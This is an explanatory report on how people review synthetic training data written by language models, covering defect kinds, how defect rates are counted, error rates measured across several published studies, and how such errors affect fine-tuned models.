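# Human review of synthetic training data written by language models

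## What synthetic training data is and what can be wrong with it

Synthetic training data is text, or labels for text, that a language model produces and that developers use to train another model, or the same one again. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Developers now routinely use synthetic data where human writing is scarce, costly or private. The AI company Reflection fine-tuned its Beam model on an earlier version's attempts at tasks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *It's All Training* (2026) describes how the company Pleias trained a family of models only on synthetic text, almost 80 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) derived mostly from some 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The paper also warns that unverified errors can enter training data when developers rely on another model's output.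 In human review, people read some or all of that output before training to find out how much of it is faulty and to address the faults.

### From prompt to trained model

The language model that writes the data is called the generator, and one unit of training data is called an example. Suppose an online kitchenware shop wants a model that answers its customers. It has a few hundred real exchanges and wants tens of thousands, so its developers write a prompt for the generator, a set of instructions in ordinary language. Long, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *On LLMs-Driven Synthetic Data Generation, Curation, and Evaluation* that an effective prompt usually contains a description of the task, some conditions on the output and a few demonstrations. Here the task is to write an exchange between a customer and a support agent. The conditions might name a product, a problem and the customer's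 mood, and two or three of the real exchanges can serve as demonstrations.

Developers vary the conditions in their requests because a generator that receives the same request again and again tends to return much the same text. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Hosen (2025) built a set of study-abroad conversations from question templates, which a script filled with a destination from a list of more than thirty, a degree level and a source of funding. Hosen began the first prompt for each conversation with "You are an experienced study-abroad advisor" and asked for a structured answer, then used a second prompt for the later turns, telling the model that it was the same advisor. *STILTS-NLI* (2026) describes a cruder method, used to train an assistant that writes commands for STILTS, a program astronomers use to process tables. The developers got about 100 examples per request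 from one tool and kept asking it for 100 more.

Filtering comes next. Programs discard duplicates and records in the wrong format, and they can run the output if it is code or arithmetic. Many developers add an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or reject examples. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's software for this kind of work. In one case, the filters kept 96,500 of 300,000 candidate database queries. The rejection rate doesn't measure how often the generator was wrong, because developers overproduce on purpose and some of the filters grade quality as well as correctness. Not every failed example is discarded. Reflection repaired, rewrote or regenerated examples that had errors or weak supporting evidence.

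Fine-tuning is further training, on a smaller and more specialised set of examples, of a model that already handles language. For each example the model receives the prompt x (the customer's message) and assigns a probability to every token y of the reply on file. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to reduce

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

a quantity that is small when the model gives the filed reply a high probability. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, tact or the shop's refund policy. A reply with a false refund period pulls on the model in the same way as a correct one.

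Synthetic examples take other forms besides question-and-answer exchanges. *The LLM Data Auditor* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists instructions with answers and dialogues of several turns as the common formats for synthetic text. Classifiers, which sort text into categories, are trained on labelled sentences. Translation systems are trained on pairs of sentences that mean the same thing, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers make such pairs by having a model translate sentences into another language and back. Preference pairs consist of two answers to one question, with the better one marked, and training on them makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse. Sometimes only half of an example is synthetic. Greco and colleagues report that the security company CrowdStrike used a model to write plain-language descriptions for database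 queries it already had from its own analysts.

The form of the data determines where faults can go unnoticed. In a preference pair, both answers may be flawless while the label showing which is better is wrong. In a translation pair, each sentence may read well but their meanings may differ, and a reviewer who reads only one of the languages will miss the difference.

### Kinds of defect

A defect is any fault that the project's written rules say should keep an example out of training or send it for correction. The kitchenware shop might meet these:

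| Kind of defect | Invented example | What a reader needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Word-choice error | "Please return the kettle in its original emballage." | Good English |
| Semantic error | The agent offers a refund up to 60 days after purchase; the shop allows 30. | The refund policy |
| Wrong label | "The kettle arrived cracked" carries the label "late delivery". | The definitions of the labels |
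| Inappropriate content | A customer mentions being 78, and the agent suggests finding a grandchild to explain the manual. | A sense of how the customer would take it |

A word-choice error is a word that does not exist, belongs to another language (*emballage* is French for packaging) or is wrong for the context, in a sentence that otherwise reads well. A semantic error is a fault of meaning: a false statement, a contradiction, a mistranslation, or a label or answer that does not fit the text. The wrong label is therefore a semantic error, but it gets its own row because the sentence itself is fine. Inappropriate content is text that is offensive, unsafe, stereotyped or socially out of place for its intended users. These categories can overlap. If the agent promises to "reimburse" a broken kettle when the shop means to replace it, the wrong word also makes the promise false, so reviewers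 need a rule for classifying the error.

All four would pass a format check. If the shop stores each exchange as a record with three fields: the customer's message, the agent's reply and a label from a fixed list, the check tests whether the record opens correctly, whether all three fields contain something and whether the label is on the list. It would accept "emballage" because it is a string of letters, "60 days" because it has the same form as "30 days", and "late delivery" because it is on the list. A list of banned terms wouldn't catch the remark about the grandchild either, because the remark contains no rude word. A spelling checker might catch "emballage", but it would miss a wrong word that is spelled correctly, such as "embalming".

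All 2,676 conversations in Hosen's study-abroad dataset passed the format check, with the speakers alternating properly and no field empty. Yet the script that filled the templates at random could produce a question about an "MS in Data Science at Harvard Medical School", a degree that does not exist. No step compared the generator's claims with an authoritative source. Running code can catch some errors. For example, some of the generators in *STILTS-NLI* wrote expressions that the astronomy program does not accept, which a trial run would reveal. But a trial run would not reveal that a valid command answers the wrong question, and a customer-service reply cannot be run at all.

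### What to count, and how bad it is

The defect rate is the share of examples in a batch that have at least one defect, and it means little unless the reader knows what counted as an example. In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (2025), a language model labeled phrases in conversations where one speaker guides another along a route on a map, with five yes-or-no attributes for each phrase. One of the researchers then checked all 504 phrases in three conversations by hand and found 48 wrong attributes, spread over 28 phrases. The defect rate is 5.6% if each phrase counts as an example and about 1.9% if each attribute does. Dividing errors by phrases gives 9.5 errors per hundred phrases, which is a legitimate number but not a defect rate, since some phrases had several errors.

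Dialogues raise the same problem in a form that simple probability can handle. Let each turn (one speaker's contribution) have a 2% chance of a defect, independently of the others. All five turns of a dialogue are clean with probability 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, so the chance of at least one defect is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096, or 9.6%.

If 2% of turns are bad and errors are independent, 9.6% of five-turn dialogues and 18.3% of ten-turn dialogues contain at least one bad turn. Two teams could review the same five-turn dialogues and correctly report 2% and 9.6%, if one counts turns and the other counts dialogues. Errors in real dialogues are often not independent, because an agent who gets the refund period wrong in one turn is likely to repeat the mistake later. The rate per five-turn dialogue could be anywhere from 2%, if the bad turns all fell in the same dialogues, to 10%, if no dialogue had more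 than one. Reviewers therefore cannot convert a rate per turn into a rate per dialogue without looking at whole dialogues.

Some faults are visible only across several turns. *Classic AI Scaffolding for LLM Social Agents* (2026), a pilot study of scenes played out by language models, used separate marks for a local failure in one action and for failures of the whole scene, such as a missing step or a defective ending. In the shop's data, for example, a reviewer who sees the turns one at a time will pass a conversation in which every reply is polite and accurate but nobody ever arranges the refund.

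The other part of the unit is the error's severity. Translators have worked on this for longer than developers of language models, and many use a scheme called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). W3C's *MQM Terminology* ties an error's severity to its effect on the usability of the text. *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to setting up an MQM evaluation, gives default multipliers of 0 for a neutral error, 1 for minor, 5 for major and 25 for severe. The European Parliament's *Evaluation of translation assignments* also divides the penalty total by the number of characters, so a long text can have more errors than a short one and still get the same mark.

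Suppose that, of 100 exchanges in the shop example, 12 have a stray comma, another 3 have a wrong word and another 2 state a false refund period. The defect rate is 17% if every fault counts, 5% if stray commas are ignored and 2% if only false statements count. If the three kinds of fault are graded minor, major and severe, the default MQM weights give a penalty of 12 + 15 + 50 = 77 points, most of which comes from the two false refund periods. But these weights reflect how an error affects a person reading the text, which may differ from how it affects a model trained on it.

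Reviewers need these rules in writing before they start. *SafeTalkCoach* (2026), which generates conversations between parents and teenagers about health, had two graduate students independently mark communication mistakes in 12 dialogues. Their inter-annotator agreement, meaning how often independent reviewers give the same verdict, was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.28. Kappa corrects for chance, so 0 is the agreement luck would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The students wrote a definition for each kind of mistake only afterwards. Twelve dialogues is a tiny sample, but both students were experienced readers judging the same material, and without definitions each was in effect measuring a different defect rate.

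### What the reading is for

The shop's developers now order a batch of 50,000 synthetic customer-service exchanges at $0.01 each, or $500 in all. Both the shop and the batch are hypothetical. A reviewer who earns $18 an hour needs one minute to read a whole exchange, so each reading costs $0.30, thirty times the price of generating the text. Reading the entire batch once would take 833 hours and cost $15,000. The developers should decide what the reading is meant to achieve before spending that money, because human review serves three different purposes.

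One purpose of human review is to measure the quality of a batch. Reviewers read a random sample and use the share of defective exchanges in it to estimate the share in the whole batch. Long and colleagues describe this as the straightforward way to judge open-ended data, though a larger sample gives a better estimate and takes more labour. If the developers fix a rule in advance for accepting or rejecting the whole batch based on the sample, they are doing acceptance sampling. Measurement barely changes the data itself. If reviewers remove a dozen bad exchanges from a sample of 400, the 49,600 exchanges they didn't read remain unchanged.

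Removing bad examples requires far more reading, and its success depends on reviewer recall, the share of defective examples that a reviewer flags. For example, if 5% of the batch (2,500 exchanges) is defective and reviewers read everything with 80% recall, they remove 2,000 defective exchanges and leave 500 among the remaining 48,000. The residual defect rate is then about 1%, assuming they discard no good exchanges by mistake. When an automatic check replaces some of the readers, the important figure is its false-accept rate, the share of the examples it passes that people then find defective.

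The remaining job is to correct the prompt or the generator, and for this, noticing patterns matters more than having a random sample. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Spectral Knowledge Interrogation*, used ChatGPT to help turn scientific papers into 22,305 questions with answers. Some answers repeatedly began "This study used", which makes no sense to someone who asked a general question and hasn't seen a study. The researchers repaired such phrases by hand. A reviewer who saw the phrase three times in the first fifty answers could have asked for a new line in the prompt instead. Greco and colleagues build their software around that idea. The user generates a small preview, reads it and revises the instructions before running the full batch. The kitchenware shop has a strong financial reason to work this way, because regenerating all 50,000 exchanges from a better prompt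 costs $500, as much as reading 1,667 of them.

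## How often generated examples contain errors

The 5% defect rate in the kitchenware shop's batch was an assumption. People who have read samples of synthetic text and counted the faults report finding them in anywhere from 2% to 98% of examples, depending on the language, the task, the generator and the rules for counting. For text that a model wrote in a widely used language from a supplied source, most of the reported rates fall between 2% and 16%.

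Many of the samples are small, so the rates below include a 95% confidence interval where the study gives a sample size. If researchers drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples and for rates near zero. They account only for chance variation in which examples were sampled, so they don't reflect reviewer mistakes, such as missing half the errors and thereby halving the measured rate.

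### Wrong words and broken grammar

The fullest counts of word-choice errors come from languages with little text online. DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, asked commercial models for short sentences in ten African languages, each with an English translation. They wanted the sentences as scripts for synthetic speech, which would in turn train speech recognisers. Linguists from the volunteer network Translators Without Borders then answered five questions about each sentence:

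- How readable and natural is it, from 1 to 7?
- Is it grammatical?
- Is every word a real word of the language?
- Is there a notable error between the sentence and its English translation?
- How well does the English preserve the meaning, from 1 to 7?

On the first scale, a scrambled sentence scores 1, and an understandable but clumsy one, such as "Many foods from community can help us health-wise", scores 5. For most languages, the linguists read 600 sentences from three or four models and then another 600 in a second round. Nobody filtered the sentences beforehand. The table gives the results for the model with the highest average readability in each language, which was OpenAI's GPT-4o in Hausa and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the other nine. Both models date from 2024.

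| Language | Readability (1–7) | Has an invalid word | Ungrammatical | Notable translation error | At least one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 6.1 | 4% | 7% | 25% | 25–36% |
| Dholuo | 5.9 | 6% | 22% | 48% | 48–76% |
| Northern Somali | 6.1 | 6% | 52% | 33% | 52–91% |
| Chichewa | 5.9 | 13% | 25% | 13% | 25–51% |
| Bambara | 6.1 | 18% | 18% | 21% | 21–57% |
| Twi | 5.5 | 29% | 38% | 54% | 54–100% |
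| Wolof | 5.8 | 34% | 7% | 31% | 34–72% |
| Hausa | 5.7 | 36% | 41% | 42% | 42–100% |
| Kinande | 3.6 | 69% | 74% | 79% | 79–100% |
| Kanuri | 2.7 | 86% | 98% | 58% | 98–100% |

The last column is calculated from the three before it. DeRenzi and colleagues don't report how many sentences had at least one fault, but that share must be at least the largest of the three rates and at most their sum.

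Eight of the ten languages passed the study's threshold for speech training, an average readability above 5. In Northern Somali, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o got nearly the same readability score (6.06 and 6.03), but when linguists answered yes-or-no questions about the sentences, they judged 52% of Claude's ungrammatical, against 22% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also had fewer invalid words and fewer translation errors. Choosing between the two models by average readability would therefore have meant choosing Claude, which made more errors.

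Whether a translation error matters depends on how the developers use the sentence. A speech recogniser trains on the Dholuo sentence alone, so only invalid words and bad grammar count as defects, and the defect rate is between 22% and 28%. For a translation system trained on the same sentence pairs, the rate would be 48% or more. A check for valid words would catch few of these defects, since 94% of the Dholuo sentences had no invalid words.

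These rates are less precise than they look. DeRenzi and colleagues report them with a ± value, such as 0.82 ± 0.38 for the share of Bambara sentences made up of real words. For a yes-or-no question, this value is the standard deviation of the answers, √(0.82 × 0.18) ≈ 0.38, not a margin of error. They give no sample size for each model in each language. If three models shared 600 sentences equally, each would have 200, and a rate of 18% would have a confidence interval of 13–24%. The ratings also depend on who reads the text. In four of the languages, differences between linguists explained more of the variation in readability scores than differences between models did, and in a separate test three of ten Kanuri speakers gave top marks to text that was in Hausa. Hausa had six times as many invalid words as Dholuo, even though it has some 50 million native speakers and Dholuo has 5 million.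 Only one linguist read the Hausa sentences, so the difference may partly reflect that reader's strictness.

Ratings for Indian languages show a similar spread. For *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) produced 540 billion tokens of synthetic text in ten languages for pretraining, the first and broadest phase of a model's training. Before they chose generators, annotators scored anonymised samples from 1 to 5. Google's Gemma-3 scored 4.2 for grammar and readability in Punjabi, 3.8 in Hindi and 1.0 in both Kannada and Oriya, so the team dropped it for Kannada and Oriya. For Kannada they chose a model that had scored 2.8 by writing in English and then translating.

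Automatic filters then checked the finished text for faults such as the wrong language, repetition and poor fluency, and discarded between 1.45% and 4.8% of it, depending on how the team had produced it. These low rates can't be a measure of how much text was faulty, because one of the chosen generators scored 2.8 out of 5 for grammar. The scores don't convert into a defect rate either, because nobody set a score below which a text counts as defective.

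### Wrong meaning

To count semantic errors, a reader needs something to check the text against. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (Devasier, Putta and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic claims that were each based on specific data. A program picked out noteworthy figures from 434 OECD statistical tables, such as a country's top-five ranking on some measure or a value that had risen for at least eight years in a row. Alibaba's Qwen3 then put the figures into words in English, Chinese, Spanish or Hindi, so it didn't have to recall any facts. Two LLM judges, Qwen3 itself and Meta's Llama 3.3, compared each claim with its data, and the researchers kept the 84% that both judges rated true.

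People then read 317 claims drawn at random from the dataset's test set. One native speaker per language saw each claim with its data, marked it as good or bad, and commented on the bad ones.

| Language | Claims read | Good | Bad | 95% interval for bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 143 | 87% | 13% | 8–19% |
| Chinese | 66 | 91% | 9% | 4–18% |
| Spanish | 59 | 88% | 12% | 6–23% |
| Hindi | 49 | 66% | 34% | 22–48% |

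The readers saw only claims that both judges had passed, so the "bad" column shows false-accept rates. The generator's defect rate before filtering was probably higher.

In 13% of the Hindi claims, the reader objected only to the phrase "among OECD countries", which the researchers later decided was acceptable. Counting those claims as good lowers the bad share to 21%, with an interval of 12–34% that overlaps the English one. Devasier and colleagues don't report rechecking the other three languages, where a more lenient reading might also have lowered the bad share. Because each language had only one reader, we also can't tell whether the generator was weak in Hindi or the Hindi reader was demanding. The 66% figure for good claims is slightly off, since 32 out of 49 would be 65% and 33 would be 67%.

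The original verdicts give a defect rate of about 15% when weighted by the number of claims in each language. If the training claims resemble the sampled ones, the same readers would mark about 11,500 of the 75,666 as bad. The verdicts seem to have caught real faults. A baseline fact-checking program that received the correct tables got 36.0% of the sampled claims right, and 42.7% after the researchers removed those marked bad, though its results then also varied more from run to run.

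Medical text gives a rate of the same order from a larger sample. Woo, Burkhart and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale*, gave hospital discharge notes to Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. It wrote questions like those that decide whether a patient may join a clinical trial, and supplied an answer, the supporting passage and an explanation. Some questions were deliberately unanswerable from the note, so that the model trained on them would learn to admit when information is missing. The researchers reviewed 1,000 questions, drawn at random from 42,498, and corrected any fault they found. Their dataset page, *MIMIC-III-Ext-Synthetic-Clinical-Trial-Questions* (2025), gives the share that needed editing:

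- yes-or-no questions: 15.6%
- questions with a number as the answer: 5.8%
- unanswerable yes-or-no questions: 14.8%
- unanswerable questions about a number: 13.4%

About 12.6% of the questions needed an edit, with an interval of 11–15%. A reader who lacked either the note or medical knowledge would miss many of the faults. The model turned a range such as 60–70% into a single figure. It answered one question with the digits from a tag that marked deleted personal information. It classified a woman's haemoglobin as too low using the normal range for men, and it generated a question about whether a woman over 70 was a candidate for future pregnancy. When a note didn't mention a disease, the model sometimes answered that the patient had never had it and sometimes that the note was inconclusive. Either answer might be defensible, but a model trained on both learns no consistent rule.

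Edits are only a rough measure of error. Some may only have improved the wording, which would make 12.6% too high. The figure could also be too low, because reviewers worked from the model's own answers and may have accepted wrong ones that seemed plausible. When the same Llama model later answered the 236 numeric questions from scratch, it matched the reviewed answer only 61.7% of the time, although reviewers had edited just 5.8% of these questions. Some of that gap is expected, because finding the highest of many readings in a note is harder than writing a question around a reading already chosen. Lenient review could explain some of the rest.

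In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted wrong labels in data for training a model to diagnose bad translations of mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Claude Sonnet 4 took a correct translation, inserted one error and labeled it with one of 28 error types, such as a confusion of operators. The error is intentional, so an example is defective if its label doesn't fit the error. Software removed statements that Lean couldn't process. Claude then classified each remaining error again, and 52,521 of 56,673 examples passed this second check.

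In a hand check of 200 examples, 196 had the right label, which gives an error rate of 2% (interval 1–5%), the lowest in any of these studies. Wang and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, in which Lean experts gave 240 verdicts on each stage of the process. The experts judged the first stage, choosing an error type and inserting the error, correct in 188 cases and wrong in the other 22%. For the second stage, they judged the error type together with the error's location, the reasoning and the proposed correction, and found fault in 33 cases, or 14%. The 2% is a fair estimate for labels alone. But Wang and colleagues also trained their model to locate and correct errors, so 14% is closer to the error rate in its training data, even if some of the faulty cases never reached the final dataset.

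The most recent count comes from an easier task, rewording a given sentence. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, had two models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B, write paraphrases and opposites of sentences expressing stereotypes, in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. Automatic filters removed ungrammatical sentences and paraphrases that had drifted from the original meaning. Native speakers checked a sample of 90 paraphrases and 90 opposites in each language, with some deliberately wrong pairs mixed in to test their attention. They accepted 91.2–97.5% of the paraphrases and 93.8–97.5% of the opposites. The data are for testing models for bias rather than training them, but developers often make training examples by paraphrasing in much the same way.

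### The measured rates side by side

For *Self-Instruct* (2023), Wang, Kordi and colleagues had GPT-3 write tens of thousands of instructions and its own answers to them. One of the researchers then reviewed 200 instructions with one example each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of the examples, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the answer was correct in 58%. All three were right in only 54%, so 46% of the examples had at least one defect.

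| Source and generator | What people read | Who read it | What counted as an error | Rate | 95% interval | Filtered first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Instruct*; GPT-3 (2022 data) | 200 instructions with answers | One researcher | Invalid task, unsuitable input or wrong answer | 46% | 39–53% | Duplicates and format only |
| DeRenzi and colleagues; Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Short sentences in Yoruba | Linguists | A word that isn't real | 4% | No sample size | No |
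| The same | Short sentences in Kanuri | Linguists | A word that isn't real | 86% | No sample size | No |
| Woo and colleagues; Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 1,000 questions on medical notes | The researchers | Any edit to question, answer or explanation | 12.6% | 11–15% | Format only |
| Devasier and colleagues; Qwen3 (2025) | 143 English claims | One native speaker | Marked "bad" | 13% | 8–19% | Yes, by two LLM judges |
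| The same | 66 Chinese claims | One native speaker | Marked "bad" | 9% | 4–18% | Yes |
| The same | 59 Spanish claims | One native speaker | Marked "bad" | 12% | 6–23% | Yes |
| The same | 49 Hindi claims | One native speaker | Marked "bad" | 34% (21% after a second look) | 22–48% (12–34%) | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, *FormalRx*; Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 200 labelled statements | The researchers | Wrong label | 2% | 1–5% | Yes, by Lean and a second labelling |
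| The same | 240 verdicts on the first stage | Lean experts | Wrong choice or insertion of an error | 22% | 17–27% | Not yet relabelled |
| The same | 240 verdicts on the second stage | Lean experts | Fault in label, location, reasoning or correction | 14% | 10–19% | Verdicts on the filter itself |
| Stepanova and colleagues; Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 90 paraphrases in each of four languages | Native speakers | Paraphrase rejected | 2.5–8.8% | 1–8% for the lowest, 5–16% for the highest | Yes, for grammar and meaning |

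The 46% comes from a generator that is now several generations old, so it is not a reliable guide to the output of a current model. The African and medical rates come from 2024 models, which newer ones have also surpassed. All the rates for the fact-checking claims and the paraphrases, and the 2% for the mathematical labels, describe text that had already passed automatic content checks. A team using a similar process can expect similar rates in its final data, but the generator's original output would have contained more errors. None of the figures comes from the strongest models of late 2026, which probably make fewer errors on the same tasks.

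### Why the rates differ

Language has the largest measured effect on the error rate. The same Claude model, given the same prompt, produced an invalid word in 4% of its Yoruba sentences and 86% of its Kanuri sentences. Kanuri and Kinande, the two worst cases, belong to the group of languages with the least digital text. The number of speakers is a poor substitute for the amount of digital text in predicting errors, since Kinande has about twice as many speakers as Dholuo but did worse.

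The choice of generator can matter almost as much within one language. In Bambara, 18% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sentences had an invalid word, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o did better in Hausa. Newer versions don't always do better. In Twi, 48% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's sentences had an invalid word, compared with 29% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. DeRenzi and colleagues conclude that developers can't know in advance which model is best for a language and have to compare several.

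A source text helps because the generator can copy facts instead of recalling them. In Hosen's study-abroad project, which had no source text, 28–40% of the answers had a factual error, well above the rates for the English claims and the medical questions. The projects differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the source alone, but a closer comparison is possible within the medical data. Numeric questions, which mostly ask for a figure stated in the note, needed an edit about a third as often as yes-or-no questions, which can require a judgment about the figure. Woo and colleagues saw the same difference when they tested their models on real patient records. The 70B model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the yes cases and on the no cases) of 82.5% when it decided whether a patient's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, had ever been too high. Balanced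 accuracy rose to 89.3% when the model only had to report the highest value and a simple rule did the comparison.

The source must also contain everything the sentence asserts. Among the OECD claims, the LLM judges were least likely to accept those about an unbroken rise or fall, and both accepted only 75% of them. Devasier and colleagues looked at 100 such cases and found that most of the problems arose because their program had given the model only the first and last values of each run, which can't show that a figure rose every year in between.

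Errors in specialised subjects are harder to avoid and to notice. Avoiding or noticing the haemoglobin mistake, for example, required knowing that men and women have separate ranges. A low error rate in a specialised field may therefore mean either that the text was good or that the reviewers weren't qualified to find its errors.

The remaining differences come from the definition of an error. *Self-Instruct* has a defect rate of 8% if only the instruction must be valid and 46% if the input and answer must be right too. One decision about how to judge a stock phrase lowered the error rate for the Hindi claims from 34% to 21%. Reviewers who judge one example at a time can also miss repetition, because each copy or near-copy may be flawless on its own. Only 37% of the 700,000 Chichewa sentences that DeRenzi and colleagues generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet were unique. Of the 42,498 medical questions,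 997 were about body mass index, nearly always because the note didn't give it.

For the shop, the closest comparisons are the English claims and the medical questions, both at about 13%, because its exchanges are in English and its developers can put the refund policy in the prompt. A newer generator might do better, so the assumed 5% is possible but optimistic. At 13%, the batch of 50,000 would contain 6,500 defective exchanges instead of 2,500. Reviewers who read the whole batch and caught 80% of the defects would leave 1,300 among the 44,800 remaining exchanges, a residual defect rate of 2.9% instead of the planned 1%.

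## How many errors a trained model can tolerate

Perhaps 13% of the exchanges in the shop's batch are defective, and a full review would reduce that to 2.9%. Whether the developers can accept either rate depends on how the defects affect the model. In published experiments, one advisor model gave worse advice after fine-tuning than before, while other models improved after training on worked solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. Much of the difference in results comes from the kind of error and whether the errors were scattered or repeated one mistake.

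### An advisor that repeated its data's mistakes

Hosen's study-abroad advisor is a useful case because readers can inspect the data, the model and the model's mistakes. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the 2,676 conversations, which passed the format check and contained no duplicates or near-duplicates. Hosen fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,274 of them and kept the other 402 for testing.

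Hosen then put 50 of the held-out questions to the fine-tuned model and to the base model, the same Mistral model without the extra training. A Claude model compared the answers without being told which model had written them. It preferred the base model on 46% of the questions and the fine-tuned model on 18%, with ties on the rest. Yet the fine-tuned model's answers were closer to the reference answers, because Gemini had written both the reference answers and the training data. Developers who looked only at similarity to the reference answers would have concluded that the training had worked.

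Checking disputed claims against official sources, Hosen found four questions on which the fine-tuned model stated a falsehood and the base model didn't:

- It required applicants to Harvard Medical School to submit scores from the GRE, a general graduate entrance test. The school asks for the MCAT, a medical one.
- It made international students in Australia eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance, after six months. In general they are not eligible and must buy private cover.
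- It listed admission steps for a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Stanford, which has no such degree.
- It named scholarships for Brazilian students in Bangladesh that do not appear to exist.

The training data already contained the same kinds of error, though not word for word. One training answer stated that students become eligible for Medicare after 12 months instead of six. Others gave entry requirements for a "Bachelor of Medicine at Oxford", a name Oxford doesn't use, and listed Commonwealth Scholarships as open to Brazilians, although Brazil is not in the Commonwealth. The match is loosest for the GRE claim, which resembles an answer with invented requirements for a Harvard degree that doesn't exist.

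To see how common such errors were, Hosen drew 40 training answers at random. Eleven (28%) contained a clear falsehood, or 16 (40%) if less certain errors count. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 55%. An LLM judge did this audit too, comparing contested claims with outside sources, and nobody checked its verdicts by hand. Hosen had planned for two people to score the models' answers but did not complete that step.

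The count of four errors to none also overstates the contrast, because Hosen looked for errors only among the 18 questions on which the judge's accuracy scores differed, and the base model scored higher on 16 of them. The case makes it very plausible that the model learned its mistakes from the data, but Hosen would have needed a second model trained on corrected conversations to show how much of the decline was due to errors in the data.

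### Varying the share of wrong answers

Training several models on different shares of wrong answers can show how many errors it takes to harm a model. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law. Between 10% and 90% of the answers in each set were correct. An LLM judge then graded each model on about 100 new questions in its subject. The table gives the share of answers graded poor or dangerous for the models whose wrong training answers were obviously wrong.

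| Wrong answers in training | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49% | 85% | 77% | 90% |
| 75% | 29% | 58% | 56% | 41% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ouyang and colleagues write in their abstract that 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically degrade domain performance", but in their results section they call the effect of the same amounts "insignificant". Their table supports the results section, since with 10% wrong answers in the training data, no model gave more bad answers than GPT-4o had given before fine-tuning.

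Counting excellent answers instead gives the abstract some support. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave 89 excellent answers in finance and 78 in law, while the models trained with 10% wrong answers gave 16 and 9. But the models trained with 25% wrong answers gave 14 and 5, only slightly fewer. If the errors were the main cause of the drop from GPT-4o, removing more than half of them should have helped much more. More likely, the correct training answers were only good by the judge's standards, and the models learned to write like them.

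Ouyang and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on entirely correct answers for comparison. The point marked "100% correct" in their graphs is GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so the graphs mix the effect of errors with the effect of fine-tuning. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, a company that supplies training data to AI developers and would benefit if people believed that small amounts of bad data are ruinous. The tables also contain mistakes: one repeats the finance results where the health results belong, and others give a score of 0% to models that had no bad answers.

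In law, models gave bad answers 10% of the time when 75% of their training data was subtly wrong, and 41% of the time when 75% was obviously wrong. Subtle errors may do less harm, but the judge may also have missed subtle errors in the models' answers, just as a hurried reviewer would miss them in the data.

These experiments give good evidence that a model performs much worse when half or more of its training examples are wrong. They give little evidence about the much lower error rates that concern the shop, where a model with no bad answers among 100 could still have a true error rate of about 3%.

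### Scattered errors and repeated ones

The loss formula helps to explain why a model can tolerate many scattered errors. Suppose that 1,000 exchanges in the shop's data state the refund period, and that 870 give the correct 30 days. Training pushes the model's probabilities towards the shares in the data. For a choice between a right and a wrong answer, with a share ε of the examples wrong, the average loss is

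−(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the model gives the right answer. This is smallest at p = 1 − ε, so here the model would give "30 days" a probability of 0.87. If the 130 wrong replies are spread evenly over 13 other periods, each of those gets a probability of 0.01. A model that always chooses the most probable answer would then be right every time.

Now suppose all 130 wrong replies say 60 days and are the only replies about kettles. The model can reduce its loss by learning to say 60 days for kettles and 30 days for everything else. It will then misinform every customer with a kettle, although the defect rate is still 13%.

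Scattered errors are harmless only under favourable conditions. Many chatbots pick each reply at random, in proportion to its probability, and such a model would give a wrong refund period 13% of the time even if the errors were scattered. If a fact occurs only once in the data and is wrong there, no correct copies offset the error. Synthetic data is also prone to repeated errors, because a generator given the same prompt tends to make the same mistake, as with Hosen's "Bachelor of Medicine".

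Real models also fall short of the ideal in the formula. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained three small or older models on data in which 20%, 30% or 40% of the answers had been replaced with wrong ones chosen at random. When Qwen2-0.5B learned to sort reviews into positive and negative, its accuracy was 94.4% with clean data and 90.7%, 81.6% and 57.7% at the three levels of error. The correct label was in the majority throughout, so a perfect learner would have lost no accuracy. Llama-2-7B, a larger model, still reached 85.1% with 40% wrong answers. On another task, it scored 52.2 with 30% wrong answers but 73.9 with 40%, which suggests that the result of a single training run is unreliable.

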